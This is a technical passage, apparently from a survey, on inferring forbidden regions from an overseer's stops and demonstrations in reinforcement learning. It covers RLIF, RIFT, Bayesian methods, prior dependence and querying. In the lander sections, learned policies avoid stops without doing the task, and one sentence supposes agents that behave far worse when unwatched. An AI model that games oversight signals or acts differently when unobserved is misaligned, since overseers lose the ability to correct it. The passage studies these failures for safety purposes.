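So far the robot has known its task and has only been unsure of the rule. Pronovost and colleagues study an agent that does not know the task's reward and has to learn from stops. Their analysis describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

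where $\gamma$ is below 1 and gives later steps less weight. If the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities it likes, the possible visit frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. The expected rate of stops is $\sum_{s,a} \phi(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, with $\phi$ as before the probability of a stop. This is linear in $d$, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Every policy on that face has the fewest stops possible.

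How much the stops reveal about the task depends on how much reward can vary across the face. Pronovost and colleagues measure this by the largest gap in true reward $r^*$ between any two points on the face:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \sum_{s,a} \big(d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\big)\, r^*(s,a).$$

The stops are less informative when the gap is larger. This is again identification relative to a use, since a face can contain many policies and still be informative if they all earn about the same reward. In the corridors the gap is as large as it could be, because a robot that never leaves its dock and one that delivers every parcel through A and B are both never stopped. The agent cannot calculate the gap, because calculating it requires the reward, which the agent does not have.

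A rule that uses only the stops to choose among the policies on the face makes the same choice whatever the task is. Unless the face is a single point, there is some task for which another policy on it is better, so no such rule can solve the problem.

### Learning from stops alone

Learning from stops alone can still work well if the overseer stops the agent for performing badly. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a reward of −1 for the step just before each human intervention and 0 for every other step, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each intervention, an expert took over and could steer for a few steps before handing back control. The expert doesn't have to steer well for the method to work, but must be more likely to step in when the agent's action is bad.

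Their simulated expert compares the agent's action with its own, using a reference estimate of how good each action is, and intervenes with a probability of about 95% if the agent's is worse by more than a threshold $\delta$. Under this model, and provided that neither the expert's own policy nor the reference policy would trigger interventions, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

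$$\min\{\text{shortfall of the reference policy},\ \text{shortfall of the expert}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ reflects how often the learned policy differs from those two. With rewards of at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, and a threshold of 0.1 can add up to 10 to the permitted loss. The guarantee weakens as the expert becomes more tolerant.

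Luo and colleagues compared this expert with one that intervened at random moments. The table shows the results with the weakest expert for each task. A score of 100 means performance equal to a strong reference expert's in the first two rows and a perfect success rate in the third.

| Simulated task | Expert's own level | Interventions on bad actions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 |
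| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 |

The timing of interventions clearly mattered, and so did the expert's judgement. When the weakest walking expert relied on a poor reference estimate, the score fell from 103 to 34. But the hopper scored 75 even when the timing carried no information, so the agent must also have been learning from something else. It probably learned from the 50 expert dataset runs it started with, which were all labelled as free of interventions.

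With a real robot arm and a human operator, the method took about 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and then succeeded in every trial. The operator intervened when the robot seemed to be performing poorly. An overseer who only enforces a forbidden region would let a clumsy but harmless robot carry on, so the absence of a stop would show that an action is permitted but not whether it is any good.

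### The lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues simulated an overseer that halts a lunar lander when its action is worse than the best one by more than a threshold of 1, 3 or 5. Higher thresholds mean fewer stops and a larger face. RLIF did well when the stops were highly informative and got worse as they became less so.

Their own method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, which is an imperfect policy the agent already has, and penalises departures from it. It maximises

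$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right],$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. If some policy avoids every stop and $\omega$ is very small, RIFT chooses from the stop-free policies as though the task's reward were $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, so it favours whatever the prior policy tends to do. RLIF corresponds to a reward of zero. It has no preference among the stop-free policies except for the more random ones.

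The paper proves that the optimal policy under this kind of penalty is never stopped more often than the prior policy. This doesn't guarantee that it does the task better, but in the lander experiments RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at all three thresholds, and the advantage was largest where the stops were least informative.

It also held up when the overseer made mistakes. The table shows success rates. The false-stop rate is the chance that the overseer interrupts a faultless run at some point, and the miss rate is the chance that the overseer overlooks any given step that should be stopped.

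| Error rate | RLIF, false stops | RIFT, false stops | RLIF, misses | RIFT, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The RLIF figures have a spread of about 0.2 either way, so their fluctuations mean little. RIFT tolerates misses well because they only reduce the average penalty. If the overseer overlooks 80% of bad steps, the average penalty for one falls from 1 to 0.2, but bad steps still look worse than good ones. False stops do more damage because they end the run and leave no record of what would have followed. Both kinds of error were random, though, whereas the impatient overseer always stopped the run on the same carpet.

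#### Three different achievements

Further tests with the lander show that a policy can avoid stops without knowing the constraint or doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues wrote simple rules for when to halt the lander, based on things an expert pilot never did, such as descending too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid stops under these rules. RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, and its behaviour varied a lot between training runs. RIFT usually landed. When the rules concerned only horizontal motion, however, some RIFT policies flew into the ground, which those rules did not cover.

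In another test, the speed rule was so strict that it would have halted the expert's landings. RIFT policies came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. The prior policy had not completely fixed their behaviour, and they could land without breaking the rule.

The robot that delivers parcels through A and B avoids stops and does its task, but it has not learned the constraint. A robot with a complete list of the forbidden corridors might still get lost on the way to the storeroom. A falling stop rate is direct evidence only that the agent has learned to avoid stops, and it also leaves fewer stops to learn from.

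Even the way software records the end of a run can teach an agent to avoid stops. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent receives no further reward once a run terminates, so it loses all later reward when it is stopped. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander this way with the penalty for stops set to zero. It should have kept its prior policy, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by treating a stopped run as cut short, so that the agent still counts the estimated value of the state it would have reached next.

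### Does a prior policy add information?

RIFT's advantage could come from the information in the prior policy or simply from having a policy to stay close to. Pronovost and colleagues made their usual priors by imitating demonstrations from the same optimal policy that determines when the simulated overseer stops the lander, so these priors contained information about the task. The researchers also tried two priors that contained no information beyond what the stops conveyed.

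One prior came from training an agent on the stops alone. It succeeded about half the time, much like the usual prior, but starting from it gave RIFT no meaningful advantage over RLIF. We would expect this from Skalse and colleagues' result that anything computed from a data source inherits its ambiguity. The other prior was a randomly initialised policy, and staying close to it was worse than using no prior. So the benefit came from the demonstrations, which showed how to land. The stops showed only what to avoid, which the demonstrations left out.

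A prior policy that helps with the task may still reveal nothing about the constraint. Suppose the robot's prior policy takes the route through E and F. If it came from recordings of the overseer driving the robot, and the overseer follows their own rule, then E and F are allowed and only three of the 12 regions remain. If it came from training in another building, all 12 remain, and in nine of them the route breaks the rule. RIFT's formula uses only the probabilities that $\pi_0$ assigns to actions, so it would treat the two priors identically. Using the prior from the other building means assuming that what was acceptable there is also acceptable in this one, and the robot's record contains no run through E or F that could test this.

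## When is a single estimate of the forbidden region unjustified?

Most constraint-inference systems return one forbidden region even when many fit the data equally well. Depending on the method, they choose among these regions using a regulariser, a stopping threshold or a prior. In the corridor example, the method of choosing determines whether the robot treats D as forbidden.

### The most likely region

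An early and influential method comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It learns from demonstrations, with the task's reward known. The demonstrator is assumed to favour good routes without always taking the best one, so that the chance of a permitted trajectory $\xi$ grows exponentially with its reward $r(\xi)$. If no demonstration enters the region $R$, the probability of seeing $N$ demonstrations is

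$$P(\xi_1,\ldots,\xi_N \mid R) = \frac{1}{Z(R)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(\xi_i)}, \qquad Z(R) = \sum_{\xi \text{ avoiding } R} e^{r(\xi)}.$$

The product is the same for every region, so the likelihood is highest when $Z(R)$ is smallest. The best region therefore rules out as much tempting behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry also assume a uniform prior, which makes every region equally probable before seeing the data. The region with the highest likelihood is then also the posterior mode, the most probable region given the data.

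Suppose three equally good routes lead to the storeroom, through A and B, C and D, or E and F, and an expert takes the first one ten times. If nothing is forbidden, the chance of this is 1 in 59,049. If one of the other routes is closed, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and if both are closed, it is 1. So the method estimates that both are closed. But forbidding C, D, or both would close the second route, and forbidding E, F, or both would close the third, so nine possible forbidden regions tie for the highest likelihood.

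Scobee and Sastry point out more generally that if the method may choose any region, forbidding everything the expert never did is always one of the best answers. They avoid this by building the region greedily, starting with nothing forbidden and repeatedly adding the single state, action or feature that rules out the most remaining probability. The algorithm stops when the next addition would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. After two rounds it has ruled out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of additions would have, and with more rounds this guarantee never falls below about 63%.

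In the three-route example, the algorithm would add C or D, then E or F, and stop. It might return {C, E}, and the robot would treat D and F as allowed. Nothing in the demonstrations supports that, and D is allowed only because C came first in the list.

The threshold also matters in practice. In a test on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would move that way. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked and marked three cells outside it. A lower threshold could have filled in the missing cells, but it might also have added more false ones.

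Choosing the smallest forbidden region that explains the behaviour became standard. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call constraint inference "ill-posed" and list this rule first among the remedies. The rule makes sense for explaining what an expert did, since a ban that didn't affect the expert's behaviour doesn't help explain it. But an agent that applies the rule when deciding how to act will treat anything the data don't show to be forbidden as permitted.

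Stops distinguish between candidate regions even less well than expert demonstrations do. An expert's route depends on what is forbidden, so never seeing the expert in E is some evidence that E is off limits. The robot doesn't know the overseer's rule, so its absence from E is no evidence either way. If a prompt overseer and a late one are equally likely, each of the 12 regions that fit the robot's record gives that record a probability of one half, so maximum likelihood alone can't choose among them. The smallest-region rule narrows them to {C} and {D} but can't choose between those two.

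### Neural networks make the same choice

Checking cells one at a time is impossible when states are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of cells with a neural network that scores each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to maximise reward under the current scores, and then the network raises its scores for what the expert did and lowers them for what the agent did. A regulariser penalises scores below 1, which pushes the network towards forbidding as little as possible.

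Their transfer experiment shows why the choice among well-fitting constraints matters. They trained a simulated four-legged robot whose forbidden region lay beyond a line behind its starting point. Their method and an adversarial imitation baseline both reached expert-level performance. They then gave the learned constraints to two other robots, a simple moving point and the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from their method led to expert-level performance. Robots using the baseline's constraints broke no rules, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints, probably because too much was off limits.

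This is good evidence against forbidding everything unfamiliar, but weaker evidence for the smallest-region rule. The true constraint was a single straight boundary that the original robot had a strong incentive to cross, so a small region was correct and the demonstrations helped locate it.

Zhang and colleagues can show only that each of their synthetic violations breaks the constraint in at least one step, but their training loss rewards a high *average* constraint score over the whole trajectory, which they found gives a smoother training signal. Applied to a stop after C and D, such a loss would push both corridors' scores up equally, and the network would tend to forbid both. The smallest-region rule would forbid only one, and the record doesn't justify either answer over the other.

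Estimates of a constraint can differ even when only one number is unknown. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the robot must not move back past a certain position, and the methods only have to estimate that position.

| Simulated robot | True limit | Zhang and colleagues' method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Four-legged robot | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

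The earlier method also trained on additional, imperfect trajectories, so the gap is not due to tie-breaking alone. But a user who saw only the last column would not know that the first estimate marks almost two units of permitted space as forbidden, or that the second marks almost one unit of forbidden space as permitted.

Another choice is whether to model the constraint as a ban or a penalty. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the shortest path earns 10 and the expert always takes a second path that earns 9. Either a ban on the shortest path or a penalty of 1.5 for using it would explain this. If the second path's reward later drops to 8, an agent that learned the ban will still take it, but one that learned the penalty will switch to the shortest path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

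### From a posterior back to one region

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to replace the single estimate with a posterior distribution, which gives every candidate constraint a probability. They proposed using this distribution to decide what to ask the expert next and to train policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty.

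Suppose each corridor is forbidden with prior probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that, as before, the overseer is equally likely to be prompt or late. Before the robot sets out, the chance that exactly one of C and D is forbidden is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the chance that both are is 0.01. The record rules out every other case, so we divide each of these by their sum, 0.19. We then multiply each result by 0.9 for each of E and F that is allowed and by 0.1 for each that is forbidden.

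| Regions | Posterior probability of each |
|---|---|
| {C}, {D} | 0.384 |
| {C, D}, {C, E}, {C, F}, {D, E}, {D, F} | 0.043 |
| {C, D, E}, {C, D, F}, {C, E, F}, {D, E, F} | 0.005 |
| {C, D, E, F} | 0.0005 |

Each additional forbidden corridor makes a region nine times less probable. The posterior mode therefore reproduces the smallest-region rule, including the tie, and would do so for any prior probability below one half. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing {C} treats D as allowed, although D is more likely than not to be forbidden, with probability $0.10/0.19 = 10/19$, or about 0.53.

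Many Bayesian methods still return a single constraint. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations. Its algorithm repeatedly changes whether a feature counts as a constraint, or how heavy its penalty is, and keeps or rejects each change according to how well it explains the rankings. This process samples the whole posterior, but the algorithm returns the mode. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) warns that a single estimate may be inaccurate and fits a distribution to each state-action pair, but its stated aim is still to find the least restrictive constraint that explains the expert's behavior.

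*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that several earlier Bayesian methods return the average constraint, which is not guaranteed to be strict enough. Its method takes a confidence level from the user, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It does this by replacing the average with a low quantile of the estimated probability that a trajectory is safe. It also checks whether a policy that obeys the constraint can still earn the reward the user wants. If not, the user learns that there are too few demonstrations and can collect more.

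This improves safety because doubt now makes the constraint stricter. We can apply the same requirement to the corridors, along with the other rules.

| How the agent picks one region | Region it returns |
|---|---|
| Posterior mode, or smallest region that fits | {C} or {D} |
| Every corridor more likely forbidden than not | {C, D} |
| Smallest region at least as strict as the true one, with 90% confidence | {C, D, E} or {C, D, F} |
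| Largest region that fits | {C, D, E, F} |

The 90% rule also produces a tie, because forbidding only C and D would give a confidence of 81%, and adding either E or F would bring it to 90%. The advice to collect more data also fails here, because more runs along the robot's two routes would not change any number in the corridor example. Subramanian and colleagues designed their method for uncertainty caused by too few demonstrations, where more demonstrations should let it relax the constraint.

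### What more data cannot revise

The record raised the probability that C is forbidden from 0.1 to 0.53 by eliminating candidate regions. It did not change the relative odds of the regions that remain, so {C} is still nine times as probable as {C, D}.

This holds generally. As before, let $\varphi$ be everything that unlimited data of this kind could reveal, and let $\theta$ be the unknown. The data depend on $\theta$ only through $\varphi$, so once $\varphi$ is fixed the likelihood is the same for every $\theta$, and Bayes' rule gives

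$$p(\theta \mid \varphi, \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \varphi)\,p(\theta \mid \varphi)}{p(\text{data} \mid \varphi)} = p(\theta \mid \varphi).$$

The data can determine the identified set, but how probability is spread within that set comes from the prior, however much data we collect. The economist Dale Poirier analysed this in 1998, and Moon and Schorfheide worked out the consequences for partially identified models in 2012. Christensen and colleagues note that a Bayesian decision can therefore depend on the prior even with unlimited data, whereas in an ordinary estimation problem the prior's influence fades.

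Corridor E is the simplest case. It was forbidden with probability 0.1 before the first run, and it keeps that probability exactly, whatever the robot learns about A to D. The overseer's habit matters in the same way. If $q$ is the prior probability that the overseer is prompt, then

$$P(\text{D forbidden} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{0.01 + 0.08q}{0.10 - 0.01q}.$$

This equals 10/19 when $q$ is one half. It falls to 0.1 if the robot is certain the overseer is late and rises to 1 if the robot is certain the overseer is prompt. If the robot considers either case even slightly more likely, the tie between {C} and {D} also breaks. A program could then report a unique mode without showing that it depended on a guess about reaction times.

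#### When learning about one corridor changes another

E keeps its prior only because we assumed that the corridors are independent. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can link the identified and unidentified parts of a model, so that the data inform both.

Suppose the overseer is equally likely to be lenient, forbidding each corridor with probability 0.02, or strict, forbidding each with probability 0.18. The prior probability that E is forbidden is still 0.1. A ban on C or D is about eight times as likely under a strict overseer, while permission to use both A and B is about 30% less likely. Together, these make the record nearly six times as likely under a strict overseer, so the probability that E is forbidden rises to about 0.16.

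This reasoning is sensible if overseers do differ in strictness across a whole building. But the increase comes entirely from that assumption, and no run through A to D can test whether it holds for E. An agent that reports 0.16 should also report the assumption.

#### No prior is neutral here

Priors that seem neutral can give different answers. Making all regions equally probable amounts to expecting half of all corridors to be forbidden, so E would have a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. A prior that is flat over the number of forbidden corridors would give different answers again.

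The same difficulty arises when researchers infer rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) shows that the most popular prior over rewards is biased. The paper proposes unbiased alternatives for three common models of behaviour and computes the centroid, or average member, of the set of rewards that fit. This average is often a more sensible summary than an arbitrary member, but it still depends on the choice of prior.

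### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

The difference is clear when the unknown is a number, such as the share of runs through B that break the rule. In the larger version of the earlier example, the robot makes 10,000 runs, and the overseer watches 4,000 and stops 600. The bounds on the share of runs that broke the rule were 0.06 and 0.66.

A Bayesian needs a prior for the share of the 6,000 unwatched runs that violate. If that prior is uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior for the violating share of all runs is spread almost evenly between the two bounds. A 95% credible interval, which has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true value, can then leave out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

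Imbens and Manski took the other approach in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004). A 95% confidence interval is a procedure that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, wherever that value lies within the bounds. Their interval starts from the estimated bounds $\hat{l}$ and $\hat{u}$ and extends each one outwards to allow for sampling error:

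$$\big[\;\hat{l} - c\,\mathrm{se}(\hat{l}),\;\; \hat{u} + c\,\mathrm{se}(\hat{u})\;\big].$$

Here se is the standard error. If the bounds coincide, $c$ is the usual 1.96. If they are far apart compared with the sampling error, 1.645 is enough, because the true value can be close to only one of them and the estimate can miss it only on that side. (An interval designed to cover the *whole* range between the bounds would have to be wider.)

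| Method | Interval for the violating share |
|---|---|
| Estimated bounds | 0.060 to 0.660 |
| Imbens and Manski, 95% | 0.056 to 0.668 |
| Credible, 95%, unwatched share uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.075 to 0.645 |
| Credible, 95%, unwatched share uniform from 0 to 0.3 | 0.065 to 0.236 |

The confidence interval is slightly wider than the bounds, and both credible intervals are narrower. Moon and Schorfheide showed that this is typical in large samples. This happens because, as *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes, the posterior concentrates on the identified set, but its shape inside the set can depend on the prior even in the limit.

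If every unwatched run broke the rule, the true share would be 0.66, and with this many runs both credible intervals would miss it nearly every time the exercise was repeated. The intervals are still correct given the prior, which assigns such an extreme case a low probability. But a safety analysis has to consider agents that behave much worse when unwatched, and a 95% interval does not guarantee that the agent isn't one of them.

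### In defence of the full posterior

A Bayesian could fairly object that much of the trouble so far comes from reporting only the mode of the posterior. The mode is the best choice only if all errors are equally bad, so that being wrong about one corridor is as bad as being wrong about four, and entering a forbidden corridor is no worse than avoiding an allowed one. People who supervise robots don't see errors this way, so the Bayesian would keep the whole posterior and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

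This works well for C and D. Take the new door that makes a route through A and C three minutes faster than the ten-minute route through A and B. An agent that settled on {D} would use it. An agent with the full posterior knows that C is forbidden with probability 10/19. If a violation is as bad as a delay of $K$ minutes, the new route is worth taking only if

$$3 \times \tfrac{9}{19} > K \times \tfrac{10}{19},$$

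that is, if $K$ is below 2.7. Hardly any overseer would rate a broken rule as less serious than a delay of under three minutes, so the agent stays out of C.

The six-minute route through E and F, by contrast, saves four minutes and is open only if both corridors are allowed. The table shows how large $K$ must be before the agent should avoid each route, for three prior probabilities that any given corridor is forbidden.

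| Prior probability for each corridor | Avoid the route through C if $K$ exceeds | Avoid the route through E and F if $K$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 minutes | 197 minutes |
| 0.1 | 2.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

The decision about C hardly depends on this prior, because the record has already established that C or D is forbidden, but the decision about E and F depends almost entirely on it. An agent with the first prior would risk E and F even if a violation were as bad as three hours' delay, while an agent with the last would refuse even if it were only as bad as two minutes' delay. Both agents reason correctly from the same record, and further runs along the old routes would never bring them closer to agreement. The decision about C is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the overseer's habit. If the robot is 90% sure that the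 overseer is prompt, the threshold in the middle row rises from 2.7 minutes to 24.

A sound loss function therefore fixes the problems caused by using the mode, but the estimate still depends on a prior that the data cannot correct. Bayesians can expose this dependence by repeating the analysis with every prior that seems defensible and reporting the range of answers. If all priors are defensible, the range for D runs from 0 to 1, which is the worst-case bound. Bayesians can also put a posterior on the identified set itself. This captures the sampling uncertainty about which regions fit and, as the 2012 paper on support functions points out, requires no prior on what lies inside the set.

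### A test for practitioners

A single estimate is justified if no other region fits the record, if every region that fits leads to the same action, if the worst possible loss from relying on the estimate is small, or if the prior used to select it is based on separate evidence. The steps below first check that the overseer model is compatible with the record, then check these conditions in order. These steps extend the sources' methods to stops.

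1. **Does any region fit?** Suppose a later run goes through C and D and finishes. Under the ideal overseer no region can explain both this run and the earlier stop, so the overseer model must be wrong. A training procedure that minimises an error will return an estimate anyway. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) uses the posterior probability that the identified set is empty as a warning that the assumptions conflict with the data. If it is high, the overseer model needs fixing before anyone relies on an estimate.

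2. **Does a second region fit?** With a small number of cells, we can add a condition to the integer program that excludes the current estimate. For {C} the condition is $(1 - O(C)) + O(D) + O(E) + O(F) \ge 1$, which requires at least one label to differ. If the program then has no solution, the estimate is the only region that fits. In the corridors it finds {D} at once. With a neural network, we can train a second network to match the data equally well while disagreeing with the first about a chosen state. Retraining from a different random starting point is a weaker check, because networks that share a regulariser may agree for that reason alone. Failing to find a rival network doesn't prove that there isn't one.

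3. **Do the regions that fit recommend the same action?** The parcel robot passes here in the original building, so it can use {C}, {D} or any other member of the set for that job. It has to repeat the check whenever the building or its own abilities change.

4. **How bad could the estimate be?** This requires the loss in the worst region that fits, in units the overseer cares about. With the new door, acting on {D} could lead to a violation on every trip, while acting on {C, D, E, F} could waste at most three minutes a trip. If three minutes is tolerable, the second estimate passes and the first does not, even though the first is over 700 times as probable under the prior of 0.1.

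5. **What evidence supports the prior?** It has to bear on the question that the record leaves open. A log of the same overseer's reaction times on another job could show whether this person is usually prompt, and so help to decide between C and D. Records from a thousand corridors in similar buildings, of which a hundred were forbidden, would support a prior of 0.1 for E, provided that E is typical of them. They would do little to settle whether the overseer objected to C or to D. If the only reason for the prior is that it makes the answer unique, the estimate fails.

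## What further evidence narrows the set, and what does it cost?

The 12 regions that fit the robot's record would still fit after a thousand more runs along the same two routes. Other kinds of evidence can shrink the set, and the table shows by how much for the ideal overseer who is either always prompt or always one step late. In the last row, the robot has the new arm that opens the six-minute route through E and F, and the overseer knows about this route and wants the parcels delivered quickly.

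| Evidence | Regions left | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More runs along the two old routes | 12 | Running time |
| A supervised trip into C and back to A | 4 if it finishes, 8 if the overseer stops it | A violation, if C is forbidden |
| Asking whether C is forbidden | 4 if it isn't, 8 if it is | One answer |
| Asking which corridor the stop at D was for | 4 if D, 8 if C | One answer |
| Asking about C, D, E and F | 1 | Four answers |
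| Watching the overseer drive a parcel to the storeroom | 3 if they go through E and F, 9 if they go through A and B | Someone has to drive |

If the robot enters C, returns to A and carries on without being stopped, C is allowed and D must have caused the earlier stop. The four regions left are {D} combined with any subset of {E, F}. If the overseer stops the trip, C is forbidden and nothing more is known about D, so eight regions remain.

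Asking about C splits the regions in the same way as the trip does. But under the earlier prior of 0.1 for each corridor, C is forbidden with probability 10/19, so the trip would break the rule slightly more often than not, and asking never would. A reason given at the time of the stop would have been just as informative. An overseer who says the stop was for D must be prompt, and a prompt overseer would have stopped the robot in C if C were forbidden.

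A stated reason can also distinguish between motives, which stops alone can't do, however many are recorded. For example, giving a robot better wheels might resolve "it was too slow" but not "it isn't allowed in there."

### Asking before acting

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes a procedure in which an agent learns what is safe by asking questions. Between runs, it can ask a person whether an action is safe in a state it has already visited, and the person answers yes or no. The agent keeps every candidate safety rule that fits the answers so far and takes only actions that all of these rules permit. Within that limit, it heads for states where the rules conflict over some action, then asks about the conflicts it found. In the corridors, the robot could drive up to the door of E and ask later whether it may go in.

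An agent that learns this way never takes an unsafe action, even during training, provided that the true rule is among the candidates, the answers are correct, and the agent knows one safe policy from the start, such as standing still. Under further technical conditions, it also ends up with a nearly optimal safe policy with high probability. Halving the permitted shortfall from the optimum at least roughly doubles the number of runs in the paper's bound, but adds only a fixed amount to the number of questions (ignoring smaller terms).

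In a small simulation with 7,000 five-step runs, the agent asked about only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions. It spent most of training on a low-reward path where it could learn the rule faster. A standard algorithm with no safety limits reached a similar final reward but took many unsafe actions during training.

This procedure leaves some uncertainty unresolved. If the only way to E is through a forbidden D, no safe policy can reach E, so the agent never needs to ask about it. The procedure is also less demanding for the person than a stop button, because they can answer questions whenever it suits them instead of watching every moment of a run to stop it in time.

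An agent with a particular task can ask even fewer questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has to reach a switch but cannot get there without dirtying a carpet, moving a box or opening a door. It may change only what it knows the user permits it to change. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before finding a permitted route or proving that there is none.

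In one of the paper's examples, a robot can take either of two routes. Both require permission for change 1, and each also requires permission for one other change, either 2 or 3. The user permits change 1 with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. A robot that pursues the most promising route starts by asking about change 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with change 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. Finding the best sequence of questions is slow in larger problems, and took about 41 seconds per question in a small grid with 14 carpets. The paper's faster rules of thumb score each question by its expected progress both towards finding a permitted route and towards ruling out all routes. They required nearly as few questions as the best sequence.

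The robot asks only about things that a useful route would change. The parcel robot in the original building has no use for E, so an answer about E wouldn't affect anything it does, even though the question would split the 12 regions more evenly (six and six) than a question about C. In an earlier paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, the same researchers studied a robot that already has a safe plan and asks questions to find a better one.

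Questions only help if the overseer can answer them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out that experts often cannot put their constraints into words, because the constraints are part of their expertise. A yes-or-no question about one corridor is easier to answer than a request for the whole rule, but the answer applies to the corridor as the overseer imagines it. An overseer who pictures a dry floor may say yes to B and still stop the robot when the floor is wet. In that case, observing what the overseer does may be better than asking.

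### Better routes not taken

If the overseer drives a parcel along the ten-minute route through A and B instead of the six-minute one through E and F, at least one of E and F is forbidden. This inference holds only if the overseer knows about the faster route and wants to use it. Someone who had never heard of the door between E and F would also go through A and B.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu state this optimality assumption precisely for Counterfactual KKT, their method of learning from synthetic violations. They take part of an expert's demonstration and consider other actions from the same starting state. They score each alternative by the reward it collects plus the most the agent could still earn from the resulting state without breaking the rule. If the expert's trajectory was the best permitted one, any alternative that scores higher must break the rule somewhere, by the same argument as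 for Chou and colleagues' lower-cost trajectories.

Future reward matters because a short stretch of behavior can be misleading. A robot may gain reward for a second by lunging forward and then fall over. The fall would explain why the expert didn't lunge, even if no rule forbade it.

In practice the method has only estimates of the robot's dynamics and future reward. It makes 64 randomly altered versions of each 24-step stretch, runs them through the learned dynamics, and keeps those that appear to outperform the expert. The researchers checked the kept versions against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of these trajectories contained a violation, so the inference held up well even with approximate models. On the robot whose rule limited its position, none of the violations came at the first step, but by the last step 83% of the trajectories were in the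 forbidden region, so looking fewer steps ahead might have missed them.

The other part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best permitted solution of a smooth problem. At that solution, either no small change would increase the reward, or the constraint blocks every small change that would. Expert behaviour that would be suboptimal without a constraint is therefore evidence that a constraint was limiting the expert. The method checks an approximate version of these conditions one step at a time, because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

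Removing either part shows what the other contributes. The table covers the five simulated robots. Ranking accuracy is the average chance that the network scores a forbidden state as more dangerous than a permitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training signal | Ranking accuracy | What the learned constraint permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Better trajectories only | 0.78 | Nothing, on all five robots |
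| KKT conditions only | 0.56 | Too much, on four of the five |
| Both | 0.75 | Somewhat too little, but much closer to the true share |

The better trajectories show which direction danger lies in, but not how far the forbidden region extends. The expert's own behaviour sets that limit. In the corridor record, the stops show the direction and the finished runs limit the region's extent.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang, Chou and Chiu measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as a share of the area that either one covers. Their method averaged 0.71, while the main earlier method that works from stored data averaged 0.43 despite having more data. On the five robots, policies trained with the constraints their method learned broke the rules 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with the earlier method's constraints, but earned less reward on three of the robots.

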